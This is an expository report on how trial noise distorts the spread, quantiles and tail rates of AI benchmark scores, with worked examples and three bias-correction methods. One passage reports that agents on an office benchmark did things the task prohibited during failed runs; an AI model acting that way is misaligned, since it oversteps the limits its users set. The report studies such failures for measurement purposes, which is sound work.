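# Correcting the spread of noisy evaluation scores: when noise corrections for distributions and quantiles work on AI benchmark results

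## Task scores, true rates and the noise between them

An AI benchmark is a collection of tasks with a rule for scoring an AI system on each one. Developers usually publish the average score, but some evaluators also want figures that depend on how scores spread across tasks, such as the share of tasks a system solves nearly every time, or its rate of harmful answers on the worst prompt in a hundred. Each task's score is an estimate from a few attempts, often only one, so some scores are too high and others too low by chance. These errors largely cancel in the average, but they make the scores more spread out than the system's true success rates.

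Econometricians have worked out how large this error is and how to remove it, provided that the noise in each score shrinks as the number of scores grows (the shrinking-noise assumption). Whether benchmark results meet this condition depends on how each score was produced.

### True rates and measured scores

A task is one unit of a benchmark suite with its own score, such as a maths problem, a prompt or a sub-benchmark. A trial is one independent measurement used to calculate that score, such as one attempt at a maths problem. A suite has n tasks, with m trials per task.

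A task's true rate is the value that a model's share of successful attempts would approach if it repeated the task indefinitely under the same settings and the same grader. For a dangerous prompt, the true rate counts harmful answers instead of successes. An evaluator can't observe the true rate and has only the measured score, which is the share of successes in m trials. The random difference between the two is trial noise.

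Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the standard statistical model, in which each attempt at a task succeeds independently with the same probability p. The measured score over m attempts has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/m, so it is right on average and noisiest for tasks that the AI model solves about half the time. The true rate p depends on the model, tool set-up and grader as well as the task.

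Here is an invented suite of ten tasks with five trials each.

| Task | True rate | First trial | Successes in five trials | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | fail | 0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | fail | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | pass | 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | fail | 1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | pass | 4 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.5 | fail | 2 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.6 | pass | 3 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.7 | fail | 3 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.8 | pass | 5 | 1.0 |
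| 10 | 0.9 | pass | 5 | 1.0 |

Tasks 5 and 6 are equally hard for this model, yet one scores twice as high as the other. The average comes out exactly right, at 0.5, for the five-trial scores and for the first trials alone. (A real draw would usually miss by a little.)

The distribution function F(x) is the share of tasks whose true rate is at most x. Two of the ten true rates are 0.2 or lower, so F(0.2) is 0.2. A quantile is the smallest x at which F(x) reaches a given share, so the 0.9 quantile, or 90th percentile, is 0.8 here. Quantiles for shares near 0 or 1 are called tail quantiles. An evaluator who treats the measured scores as true rates gets naive estimates of F and its quantiles. The naive F(0.2) is 0.4, twice the true value, and the naive 90th percentile is 1.0.

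### What an average hides

Two models with similar average scores can differ widely in how consistently they pass the same task. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 507 business workflows, such as refunds and booking changes, with 20 trials per task. GPT-6 Astra passed 58.31% of its trials and the open-weight model Kimi-K3 passed 57.37%. But Astra passed all 20 trials on 231 tasks, some on 129 and none on 147, while Kimi-K3 passed all 20 on only 68, some on 408 and none on 31. A firm that wants to hand over a job without checking the result should care about how many tasks a model passed in every trial, but one that can check cheaply and retry might well prefer Kimi-K3.

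Evaluators often summarize this with two numbers. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks, and pass@k is the chance that at least one does. For a task with true rate p, these are p^k and 1 − (1 − p)^k. When k is greater than 1, neither is linear in p, so both depend on the distribution of true rates and not only on its average. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both average 0.44, but Sol has the higher pass^8 (0.18 against 0.13) and Astra has the higher pass@8 (0.76 against 0.64).

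When an agent solves a task only some of the time, its failed runs can also do harm. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests AI agents in a simulated office. Of the 94 tasks with three scored runs, the best agent solved 84.0% at least once and 50.0% every time. On 16 of the 32 tasks with mixed results, the agent did something the task prohibited during a failed run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, a gap that a single accuracy figure does not show.

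With harmful behaviour the interest moves to the upper tail. A deployed model answers so many queries that the most dangerous ones dominate the risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives a rule of thumb: the 99th percentile of the per-query harm rate indicates what to expect in 100 queries, and the 99.99th what to expect in 10,000. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked identical on one answer per request, each responding harmfully to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had produced at least one harmful answer to 74.0% and Qwen to 63.9%. (The single answers came from greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest next word, and the 10,000 from ordinary random sampling, so the number of trials is not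 the only difference.)

Noise in the tails makes it easy to overstate the case for looking at them. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) scored one response per prompt from eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, and averaged the risk score over each model's worst 5% of prompts. They report more than twofold differences in tail exposure between models with similar average risk, but their main results show no difference that large between models with close averages. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, have mean risks of 0.46 and 0.45 and worst-5% averages of 3.50 and 3.78. Some prompts also probably land in a model's worst 5% because the single response scored happened to be bad.

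### Three layouts of evaluation data

What an evaluator can learn about the distribution depends on how many trials each score is based on and what counts as a trial. Most evaluation data come in one of three layouts.

- **(a) One pass-or-fail result per task.** Here m = 1, and every measured score is 0 or 1. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses leaderboard data of this kind from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair problems with one answer per problem from each system.
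- **(b) One run, with many items inside each task.** The tasks are sub-benchmarks or task types, and each item inside them serves as a trial. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) has 33 types of office-software task with ten variants each. The variants change the records and field values but keep the operation the same, so n = 33 and m = 10.
- **(c) Repeated runs of each task.** Li and colleagues' data have n = 507 and m = 20. Wang's data on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, go much further, with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model.

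In layout (b), the amount of trial noise depends on whether the true rate refers to the ten variants tested or to all the variants that could have been used. If a model always solves five of the ten and never solves the other five, rerunning the same ten gives 0.5 every time, with no noise. Ten fresh variants drawn from the same mix would give scores with a standard deviation of about 0.16. *Terminal Agents* uses the second definition and treats the ten variants as draws from the task type's range of difficulty. This suits anyone who wants to know how an agent handles that kind of work in general.

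### How noise widens the spread

A measured score is a true rate plus trial noise. The noise averages zero on every task, easy or hard, so it has no correlation with the true rate, and the variances of uncorrelated quantities add. This gives the law of total variance:

variance of measured scores = variance of true rates + average variance of trial noise

In the ten-task suite, the true rates have a variance of 0.06. The average of p(1 − p) is 0.19, so with five trials per task, noise adds 0.19/5 = 0.038 and the expected variance of the scores is 0.098. The scores in the table happen to have a slightly higher variance, 0.114. With one trial per task, the expected variance would be 0.25, more than four times the variance of the true rates.

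Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a suite of tasks whose true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The true rates have a variance of 1/12, and scoring each task on one pass-or-fail trial adds noise with an average variance of 1/6, twice as much. Averaging n trials per task divides the noise variance by n.

| Trials per task | Ten-task suite: total variance | Share due to noise | Miller's even spread: total variance | Share due to noise |
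|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 76% | 0.250 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.155 | 61% | 0.167 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.098 | 39% | 0.117 | 29% |
| 20 | 0.070 | 14% | 0.092 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.062 | 3% | 0.085 | 2% |

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in single-trial scores that comes from real differences between tasks, which equals one minus the noise share at one trial. It is 0.24 for the ten tasks and one third for Miller's suite.

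Both suites have the same total variance at one trial, 0.250, although their true rates differ in spread, because scores of 0 and 1 with average μ always have variance μ(1 − μ), whatever true rates produced them. Two tests with equal averages can therefore divide the same total differently between spread in true rates and noise. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency, describes two parts of the BIG-Bench Hard suite on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. On the word problems about simple tables, models tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong, and the questions differed a good deal from one another. The logic questions differed less, and the models were less consistent on them from one attempt to the next.

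When real tasks are rerun, individual scores change but the mean stays steady. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), repeat runs tended to score below the benchmark's recorded score for successes and above it for failures. Averaged over all tasks, the change was 0.03 or less for every model. The noise was also concentrated in a minority of tasks. The median task's score hardly changed across repeats, while the tasks that did vary had a standard deviation of 0.350. Of 24 tasks that passed at least once in five runs, 12 passed every time, and a single run cannot distinguish those 12 from the rest.

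Setting the model's sampling temperature to zero removes trial noise by making the model give the same answer every time, but Miller advises against this unless the model at temperature zero is the one of interest. In Miller's true-or-false example with evenly spread true rates, every rate above one half becomes 1 and every rate below it becomes 0. This triples the variance of the true rates, from 1/12 to 1/4, so the evaluator is no longer measuring the original system.

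### Trial noise and the choice of tasks

Rerunning a suite gives new answers to the same questions, but no information about other questions that might have been picked. Wang separates prediction noise, called trial noise here, from data noise, called task-sampling noise here, which comes from having sampled these questions rather than others just as good. Suppose model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52, and neither would ever change an answer. There is no trial noise, but another 100 questions from the same source would typically shift a model's total by about 5, so B's lead of 2 is very weak evidence that B is better.

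Which sources of noise matter depends on what the score is meant to measure. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the specific questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Only generalized accuracy involves task-sampling noise. Milletarì and Kundu simulate the difference with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each. The average score is 0.4825, with a standard error of 0.020 for benchmark accuracy and 0.073 for generalized accuracy. Treating all 400 attempts as separate tasks gives a standard error of 0.025, which is far too small for generalized accuracy because repeating a task doesn't add a new one to the sample.

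Adding tasks reduces both kinds of noise in an average, because the variance of the average is the whole sum in the law of total variance divided by n. When estimating the distribution of true rates, adding tasks reduces only the task-sampling noise. It gives a more precise picture of the distribution of measured scores, which still differs from the distribution of true rates. With ten thousand tasks like the ten above and five trials each, the variance of the measured scores would be very close to 0.098, while the variance of the true rates would still be 0.06. Only more trials per task bring the variance of the measured scores down towards that of the true rates. Someone studying the distribution wants to measure the spread of true rates, which is a nuisance to someone estimating an average.

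Some errors fit neither description. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) examined 141 responses to prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark, using a panel of three AI models as judges. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average safety score, while random variation between repeated calls accounted for less than 0.5%. The judge's effect is an example of shared noise, which is error that affects many tasks at once because they share a grader, a prompt template or a faulty server. A strict judge lowers scores across the whole suite, and running more tasks or trials with the same judge repeats the error.

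## How noise biases the distribution and its quantiles

The law of total variance gives the amount by which noise widens the distribution overall, but an evaluator who reports a 95th percentile, or the share of tasks above some cut-off, needs to know how far noise moves that figure. Jochmans and Weidner (2022), in *Inference on a Distribution from Noisy Draws*, derived an approximate answer for any smooth distribution of true values. In one of their examples, from economics, researchers estimate how much each teacher adds to pupils' test results and then study how the estimates vary across teachers. Each estimate is based on a limited number of pupils, much as a task's score is based on a limited number of trials.

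### The model

Jochmans and Weidner write each measured score as

measured score = θ + (σ/√m) × ε

Here θ is the task's true value, which is its true rate when the score is a share of successes. The error ε has mean 0 and variance 1, and σ² is the noise variance of a single trial, so a score based on m trials has noise variance σ²/m. Some tasks can be noisier than others, and the noise can depend on the true value. The derivation also needs these conditions:

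- The tasks are independent draws, and so are their errors. A strict judge who lowers every score breaks this condition.
- The errors ε vary continuously and have the same distribution for every task, whatever its θ and σ. Tasks can differ in the size of their noise but not in its shape.
- The true values have a smooth density f. The density is the slope of F, and it is high where many tasks have similar true values.

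Pass-or-fail scores violate the second condition, because m trials allow only m + 1 different scores. Tasks can have different numbers of trials, as long as trials are missing for reasons unrelated to the results. If a task has only m/2 trials, doubling its σ² accounts for the difference.

### From single tasks to the whole distribution

The usual tool for small errors is a Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point by a straight line plus a term for its curvature. Suppose an evaluator wants the average of some smooth function φ(θ) over all tasks and plugs in the measured scores. The straight-line term drops out because the errors average zero, and the curvature term leaves a bias of

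average of φ″(θ)σ² / (2m)

where φ″ is the second derivative. For φ(θ) = θ² this is the average of σ² divided by m, the same noise term as in the law of total variance. Pass^2, the chance of two successes in a row, is an average of this kind. In the ten-task suite its true value is 0.31, and squaring the five-trial scores gives 0.348 in expectation.

The naive F(x) is also an average over tasks, but each task contributes 1 if its score is at most x and 0 otherwise. This step function is flat everywhere except at x, where it jumps and has no derivative. With a cut-off of 0.80, a small upward error is enough to change the contribution of a task with a true value of 0.79 from 1 to 0. The formula above misses this effect if the jump is ignored, and wrongly gives a bias of zero.

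Jochmans and Weidner get round this by averaging over the true values first. Hold the error at a fixed value, write δ for ε/√m, and shift every task by δσ. The share of tasks that end up at or below x is

G(x, δ) = probability that θ + δσ ≤ x

As δ increases, each task still jumps from one side of x to the other, but different tasks jump at different moments. With true values spread smoothly around x, the share G changes smoothly, so it has a Taylor expansion even though the single steps do not. When σ is the same for every task, the expansion is

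G(x, δ) = F(x − σδ) = F(x) − σδ f(x) + ½σ²δ² f′(x) + …

The last step is to average over the errors. Since δ has mean 0 and variance 1/m, the second term vanishes and the third becomes σ²f′(x)/(2m). When σ differs between tasks, the same steps give the general result:

expected naive F(x) = F(x) + b_F(x)/m + remainder

b_F(x) = derivative with respect to x of ½ E[σ² | x] f(x)

E[σ² | x] is the average single-trial noise variance among tasks whose true value is x. The remainder is of order 1/m^(3/2) or smaller.

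If σ is an exact function of θ, one more step is necessary, because a large δ could push some tasks past others and G might no longer change smoothly. Jochmans and Weidner show that if ε has a finite fourth moment, errors this large have a probability of order 1/m², which is too small to affect the result.

The formula can be read as the net movement of tasks across the cut-off x, since noise moves some tasks from just below x to just above it and others the opposite way. If more tasks lie just above x than just below, more move down than up, and the naive F(x) is too high. In a bell-shaped distribution, this happens throughout the left half, where the density is rising, while F(x) is too low throughout the right half. Where the density is flat and the noise is equal everywhere, the movements cancel and there is no bias of order 1/m. If the noise is larger on one side of x, tasks on that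 side move further, so F(x) is biased even where the density is flat.

### Quantiles move outwards

The naive quantile at share τ is the point where the naive F reaches τ. If the naive F is too low at the true quantile q, one has to go further to the right before it gets there. The extra distance is roughly the shortfall in F divided by the slope of F, which is f(q). So the bias of the naive quantile is approximately

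−b_F(q) / (f(q) m)

For a normal distribution of true values with mean η and standard deviation ψ, and noise unrelated to θ, this becomes (σ²/m)(q − η)/(2ψ²). Quantiles below the median are therefore too low and those above it too high, by an amount proportional to their distance from the median. The median itself has no bias of order 1/m.

Jochmans and Weidner mistakenly reverse the signs in the sentence after this formula, both in the journal and in their 2019 draft. The formula is correct, and it agrees with their statement a few pages later that the naive estimate picks out a quantile that is "too extreme, on average".

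Their normal example has a second slip. The bias of F should be −(x − η)σ²/(2ψ³m) times the standard normal density at (x − η)/ψ, but they print ψ² in place of ψ³. The two agree when ψ = 1, but for scores between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.25, the printed formula would give only a quarter of the correct bias.

### A worked example

Let the true values be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the noise be normal with variance σ²/m = 0.25. The measured scores are then exactly normal with variance 1.25, which makes the approximation easy to check.

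At x = 1 the true F is 0.841. The measured scores have a standard deviation of √1.25, or 1.118, so the naive F(1) is on average 0.814, the share of a standard normal distribution below 1/1.118 = 0.894. The exact bias is −0.027. The formula gives −0.030, which is half the noise variance times the slope of the normal density at 1, −0.242. The true 90th percentile is 1.28, and the measured one is 1.28 × 1.118 = 1.43. The formula multiplies by 1.125 instead, which gives 1.44.

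With noise variance 1, as large as the variance of the true values, the approximation drifts.

| Quantity | True | Measured, noise variance 0.25 | Formula | Measured, noise variance 1 | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(1) | 0.841 | 0.814 | 0.811 | 0.760 | 0.720 |
| 90th percentile | 1.28 | 1.43 | 1.44 | 1.81 | 1.92 |
| 99th percentile | 2.33 | 2.60 | 2.62 | 3.29 | 3.49 |
| Share of tasks above 2.33 | 1.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 5.0% | 4.1% |

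At x = 1 the formula now gives a bias of −0.121, but the exact bias is −0.081. Someone who knew the true density and subtracted the formula's bias would turn an estimate that is 0.081 too low into one that is 0.040 too high. The formula overstates the size of the bias in F at x = 1 and understates it in the far tail, so no single adjustment would correct the formula.

The last row is the most worrying for anyone counting dangerous prompts or very hard tasks. When noise and true values have equal variance, five times as many tasks appear to be beyond the cut-off as really are.

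Noise makes up 20% of the total variance in the first case and 50% in the second. Miller's evenly spread suite has the same noise shares with 8 and 2 trials per task, respectively. The ten-task suite would need about 13 and 3.

### How fast the noise must shrink

The 1/m formula describes the bias well only when the noise is small. Jochmans and Weidner formalize this with the shrinking-noise assumption, under which m grows along with n. The assumption helps determine which errors are small enough to ignore when n is large and m is moderate, even though evaluators don't actually add trials every time a suite gains a task. If m stayed fixed while n grew, subtracting b_F(x)/m would still leave some error.

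The coverage of a confidence interval depends on the size of the bias relative to the sampling error. With n tasks, the standard error of the naive F(x) is about √(F(x)(1 − F(x))/n). The bias is b_F(x)/m, so the ratio of bias to standard error is proportional to √n/m. A naive 95% interval therefore covers the true value 95% of the time in large samples only if √n/m, or equivalently n/m², goes to zero. The exceptions are points where b_F is zero, such as the median of a normal distribution.

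Suppose the true values are normal with variance 1, a single trial has noise variance 2, and each task gets 20 trials. With 500 tasks, the naive 95% interval for F(1) covers the true value about 89% of the time. With 5,000 tasks and still 20 trials each, coverage falls to about 42%, because adding tasks narrows the interval without reducing the bias.

Jochmans and Weidner's simulations have the same pattern. They drew true values from a normal distribution with variance 1 and set the single-trial noise variance to 5. They then tested at the 5% level whether F took its true value at each decile, so a valid test would reject in 5% of the simulated samples.

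| Tasks (n) | Trials (m) | n/m² | Naive test rejects at the 10th percentile | Naive test rejects at the median | Corrected test rejects at the 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 5.6 | 48% | 7% | 6% |
| 100 | 4 | 6.3 | 70% | 6% | 6% |
| 200 | 5 | 8.0 | 93% | 6% | 5% |

The naive test gets worse as the data grow because n/m² rises, even though the number of trials also rises. In the last row, the noise variance is 5/5 = 1, as in the second worked case, and the naive F at the 10th percentile is too high by 0.082 on average. That is nearly four times the standard error of 0.021 that true values would have given. The corrected test, which subtracts an estimate of the bias, does less well at some other deciles, rejecting in up to 10% of samples.

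Seventy-two measurements per unit can still be too few to ignore the bias. Jochmans and Weidner looked at prices of 48 goods and services in 52 US cities over 72 quarters and measured how far each price stood, on average, from the price in Albuquerque. That gives 2,448 averages of 72 values each, and n/m² is 0.47. The tails of the naive distribution still fell outside the 95% confidence band around the corrected one. (Prices in successive quarters resemble each other, so 72 quarters hold less information than 72 independent trials would.)

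### The condition after a correction

Subtracting a good estimate of b_F(x)/m leaves the remainder of the expansion. If the remainder is of order 1/m^(3/2), it is small compared with the standard error only when n/m³ goes to zero. If the noise has no skew, the third-order term vanishes and the remainder is of order 1/m², so n/m⁴ going to zero is enough. Both conditions are much weaker than the one for the naive estimate.

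In their September 2019 draft, Jochmans and Weidner assume noise without skew, so they require n/m⁴ to go to zero, and they add that skewed noise would change this to n/m³. In the journal version they drop the assumption, enlarge the remainder to 1/m^(3/2) and give n/m³ in the introduction. But the formal results for the corrected estimates still have n/m⁴, and one proof still uses the old remainder of 1/m². These look like leftovers from the draft. For skewed noise in general, the condition in the introduction is the right one, because n/m⁴ can go to zero while a remainder of order 1/m^(3/2) grows relative to the standard error. This would happen, for example, if m grew like n to the power 0.3.

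Skewed errors are less of a problem when each score averages m independent trials. Averaging makes the errors more symmetrical as well as smaller, so the third-order term falls like 1/m² even when errors in single trials are skewed. If the other conditions hold, it is then enough that n/m⁴ goes to zero. This fits a simulation in the 2019 draft, where the corrections worked about as well with strongly skewed errors as with normal ones.

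### The same bias from a smoothed estimate

*Kernel Estimation for Panel Data with Heterogeneous Dynamics* (Okui and Yanagi, 2018) derives the same leading term without assuming that the noise has the same shape for every task. It replaces the step at the cut-off with a smooth S-shaped curve, so that a task just below the cut-off counts as slightly more than half and one well below it counts as nearly 1. The bandwidth h sets the width of the curve. Because the curve is smooth, each task's contribution has derivatives, and an ordinary Taylor expansion works. For averages like the scores here, the term of order 1/m is again the derivative of ½E[σ² | x]f(x).

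This approach introduces many further error terms. To approximate the true F closely, h has to shrink as n grows, which makes the curve steeper and harder to approximate. The jth term of the expansion is of order 1/(m^(j/2) h^(j−1)), so a small h inflates every term from the third onwards. Okui and Yanagi get their best result by using infinitely many terms, which requires noise with finite moments of every order, a curve with infinitely many derivatives, and an infinite series of bias terms with a finite sum. They also need n/(m³h⁴) to go to zero. With the standard choice of h, which shrinks like n^(−1/3), n⁷/m⁹ must therefore go to zero. The number of trials then has to grow so fast that even the leading bias becomes negligible next to the standard error, so correcting for it does not relax the condition.

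Another option is to keep the step and do without a formula for the bias. *Panel Data Analysis with Heterogeneous Dynamics* (Okui and Yanagi, 2018) studies the naive estimate when the shape of the noise can vary from unit to unit. It shows only that the bias shrinks almost as fast as 1/m^(2/3), and gives no expression for the bias that one could subtract. Its condition for valid naive intervals is slightly stricter than n³/m⁴ going to zero. The paper adds that with normal errors the bias is of order 1/m and the condition relaxes to n/m² going to zero, as Jochmans and Weidner found.

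To compare these conditions, suppose a suite grows to ten times as many tasks. The number of trials per task must then grow by more than the factor in the last column.

| Estimate of F | Noise | Must go to zero | Growth in trials for ten times the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (Jochmans and Weidner) | Same shape for every task | n/m² | more than 3.2 times |
| Corrected (Jochmans and Weidner) | Same shape, possibly skewed | n/m³ | more than 2.2 times |
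| Corrected (Jochmans and Weidner) | Same shape, no skew | n/m⁴ | more than 1.8 times |
| Naive (Okui and Yanagi) | Shape can vary | slightly more than n³/m⁴ | more than 5.6 times |
| Smoothed (Okui and Yanagi) | Shape can vary | n⁷/m⁹ | more than 6.0 times |

An evaluator can't tell from these growth rates alone whether 20 trials are enough for 500 tasks, because that also depends on σ² and on the shape of the distribution. Okui and Yanagi advise using the unsmoothed estimate in practice because it is simpler and needs fewer trials. They present the smoothed version's bias formula as mainly of theoretical interest.

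## Three ways to remove the bias

The bias formula depends on the density of the true values and on the noise variance. An evaluator observes neither, so a correction has to estimate the bias from the noisy data. Jochmans and Weidner give two ways to do this in the published article and a third in the 2019 draft. The simplest example of the idea is a much older correction for the variance.

### Subtracting noise from the variance

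Noise adds its own average variance to the variance of the scores, so an evaluator can estimate that amount and take it off:

corrected variance = variance of measured scores − average of s²

Here s is the standard error of a task's score, so s² equals σ²/m in the model above. The variance of the measured scores must be calculated with n − 1 as the divisor. For a pass-or-fail task with measured score p̂, the unbiased estimate of s² is p̂(1 − p̂)/(m − 1), which requires at least two trials. Dividing by m instead of m − 1 makes the estimate a fifth too small when m is 5.

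In the ten-task suite with five trials per task, subtracting the average s² of 0.034 from the scores' variance of 0.127 leaves 0.093, compared with a variance of 0.067 for the true rates. (These variances are a little higher than the ones given earlier because the divisor here is n − 1.) The correction is right on average over many draws, but the scores in this draw happened to be unusually spread out, so it removed only a little over half of the excess variance.

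Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, trace this estimator to a 1954 paper by the statistician William Cochran. They apply it to fairness, estimating how much a classifier's performance differs between groups of people, such as speakers of different languages. Each group corresponds to a task in this report, and the people in the group correspond to trials.

Researchers and software tools usually measure such gaps with other statistics, such as the difference between the best and worst group. Lum and colleagues tested five of these and the variance in simulations, and all six overstated the true gap on average. They divided about 5,000 people into 5 to 150 equal groups, so more groups meant fewer people in each and noisier scores. A classifier's performance would therefore tend to appear to vary more across 40 languages than across 15 age bands, even if the true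 spread were the same.

They then tested the corrected variance on 100 groups. The true accuracy was either 0.8 in every group or evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.9, and the groups either had 50 people each or ranged from 10 to 90 people. In all four cases the corrected estimates centred on the true variance, while the uncorrected ones did not. With 50 people per group and a true accuracy of 0.8 everywhere, noise alone gives an expected variance of 0.0032, or a standard deviation of almost 6 percentage points between identical groups.

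Confidence intervals computed with the bootstrap need a second noise correction. The bootstrap, a common method, draws new samples with replacement from the data and recalculates the estimate each time. Lum and colleagues resampled the people within each group. The original accuracy already contained noise, and resampling added a second layer of nearly the same size, so subtracting s² once was not enough. Their "double-corrected" estimator subtracts the variance of both layers from the estimate in every bootstrap sample. For a group of size k with true accuracy μ, that combined variance is 2μ(1 − μ)/k − μ(1 − μ)/k².

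The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the true variance.

| True accuracy and group sizes | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same accuracy, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Same accuracy, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Different accuracy, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Different accuracy, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

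The choice can reverse a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and compared the share of high earners it identified across racial and age groups. The uncorrected intervals for the variance excluded zero, which pointed to a real gap, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test set, about 15 people, so its score was very noisy.

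Jochmans and Weidner also tried Cochran's correction in their simulations, where the true variance was 1. With 200 tasks and 5 trials each, the uncorrected variance was too high by 0.99 on average and the corrected one too low by 0.01. A 5%-level test of whether the variance equalled 1 rejected that value in every sample without the correction and in 6% of samples with it. With 50 tasks and 3 trials each, the correction lowered the rejection rate from 97% to 8%.

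A corrected variance gives a corrected percentile only if one assumes a shape for the distribution. The three methods below correct F(x) directly, so they don't need that assumption.

### The analytic correction

This method estimates the bias formula directly, using a bell-shaped weight that is larger for tasks nearer the cut-off x. Its inputs are each task's measured score and s², the cut-off, and a bandwidth h that sets how far the weight extends from x.

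1. Compute the naive F(x).
2. For each task, compute u = (measured score − x)/h.
3. Estimate the bias as B(x) = [sum over tasks of s² × u × φ(u)] / (2nh²), where φ is the standard normal density.
4. The corrected estimate is the naive F(x) minus B(x).

A task just above x has a positive u and raises the estimated bias, while a task just below x lowers it. This matches the earlier explanation of tasks crossing the cut-off.

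With a small h, the estimate follows the slope of the density closely but is erratic because it relies on few tasks. A larger h makes the estimate steadier but flattens the slope, so the correction is too small. Jochmans and Weidner choose h by cross-validation, minimizing an estimate of the total squared gap between the corrected curve and the true one. Their theory also requires h to shrink at least as fast as 1/√m, so it should not be much wider than the noise's standard deviation.

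The same estimate can be used to correct quantiles. Jochmans and Weidner use it to change the quantile level, rather than dividing B by an estimate of the density as the bias formula for quantiles does. In the tails the density is close to zero, so dividing by it would turn small errors in the density estimate into large errors in the corrected quantile.

1. Find the naive quantile q̂ at the level wanted, τ.
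2. Estimate the bias there, B(q̂).
3. Set τ* = τ + B(q̂).
4. The corrected estimate is the measured score at level τ*.

In the normal example with noise variance 0.25, the naive 90th percentile is 1.43. B(1.43) is about −0.022 when there are many tasks and the bandwidth is small, so the evaluator reports the 87.8th percentile of the measured scores, which is 1.30. The true 90th percentile is 1.28.

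For a confidence interval around a corrected quantile, Jochmans and Weidner recommend a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks and leaves each task's score unchanged. This avoids the problem that Lum and colleagues found, because it adds no second layer of noise to the scores. Resampling makes sense for tasks drawn from a larger population, but not for a fixed list of groups, such as every racial category in a census.

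The proof that the analytic correction works assumes the noise variances are known. Jochmans and Weidner conjecture that the correction also works with estimated variances, and in their simulations they estimated each task's variance from that task's three to five trials.

### The split-sample jackknife

The leading bias is proportional to 1/m, so it is twice as large in an estimate from half the trials as in an estimate from all of them. The difference between the two estimates shows how large the bias is, without a formula for it. This method needs the separate result of every trial.

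1. Score each task on all m trials and compute the naive F(x).
2. Split the trials into two equal halves, score every task on each half alone, and compute the naive F(x) for each half.
3. The corrected estimate is twice the full-sample F(x) minus the average of the two half-sample estimates.

For a quantile, the same steps apply with the naive quantile in place of F(x). If m is odd, each part's estimate gets a weight equal to its share of the trials. With five trials split into two and three, the corrected estimate is 2 × F(all five) − 0.4 × F(two) − 0.6 × F(three).

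In the normal example, the naive F(1) averages 0.814. Each half has noise variance 0.5, so its F(1) averages 0.793. The corrected value is 2 × 0.814 − 0.793, or about 0.836, compared with a true value of 0.841.

The jackknife leaves a little of the bias because F(1) falls more slowly as noise variance increases. Raising the variance from 0 to 0.25 lowers F(1) by 0.027, but raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers it by only 0.022, and the jackknife uses the second drop as its estimate of the first. The two drops differ more when there is more noise. At a noise variance of 1, the naive value is 0.760 and the half-sample value is 0.718, so the corrected value is 0.802 and about half of the bias remains.

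The method needs no noise variances or bandwidth. Any split will do when the trials are independent, and averaging over several random splits makes the result depend less on how the trials are grouped. However, the corrected curve can go below 0, exceed 1, or decrease as x increases. For example, if every full-sample score is below x but a tenth of the half-sample scores are above it, the corrected F(x) is 1.1.

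The jackknife also removes a bias that the other two methods do not. Some scores are biased even for a single task because they are not simple averages of trial results. For example, squaring the observed success rate gives a biased estimate of pass^2. Halving the number of trials doubles this bias too, so the same subtraction removes it.

Jochmans and Weidner show this with their data on city prices. Besides the average gap from the Albuquerque price, they calculated how much the gap varied over time and how strongly it persisted from one quarter to the next. Estimates of both from a single series are biased. The jackknife shifted both distributions markedly, moving almost all of each towards higher values.

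### Adding noise and working backwards

The method in Jochmans and Weidner's 2019 draft also compares two noise levels, but it creates the noisier one artificially. It suits an evaluator who has a published table of task scores and standard errors but no separate trials. The inputs are the measured scores, their standard errors s, and a number λ that sets how much noise to add.

1. Compute the naive F(x).
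2. For each task, compute Φ((x − measured score)/(λs)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and average over tasks. Call the result F_λ(x).
3. The corrected estimate is [(1 + λ²) × naive F(x) − F_λ(x)] / λ².

The average in step 2 is the expected value of the naive F(x) after adding normal noise with standard deviation λs to every score. Φ gives this expected value exactly, so no random numbers are needed. The added noise multiplies the total noise variance, and therefore the leading bias, by 1 + λ². Step 3 extrapolates back to zero noise.

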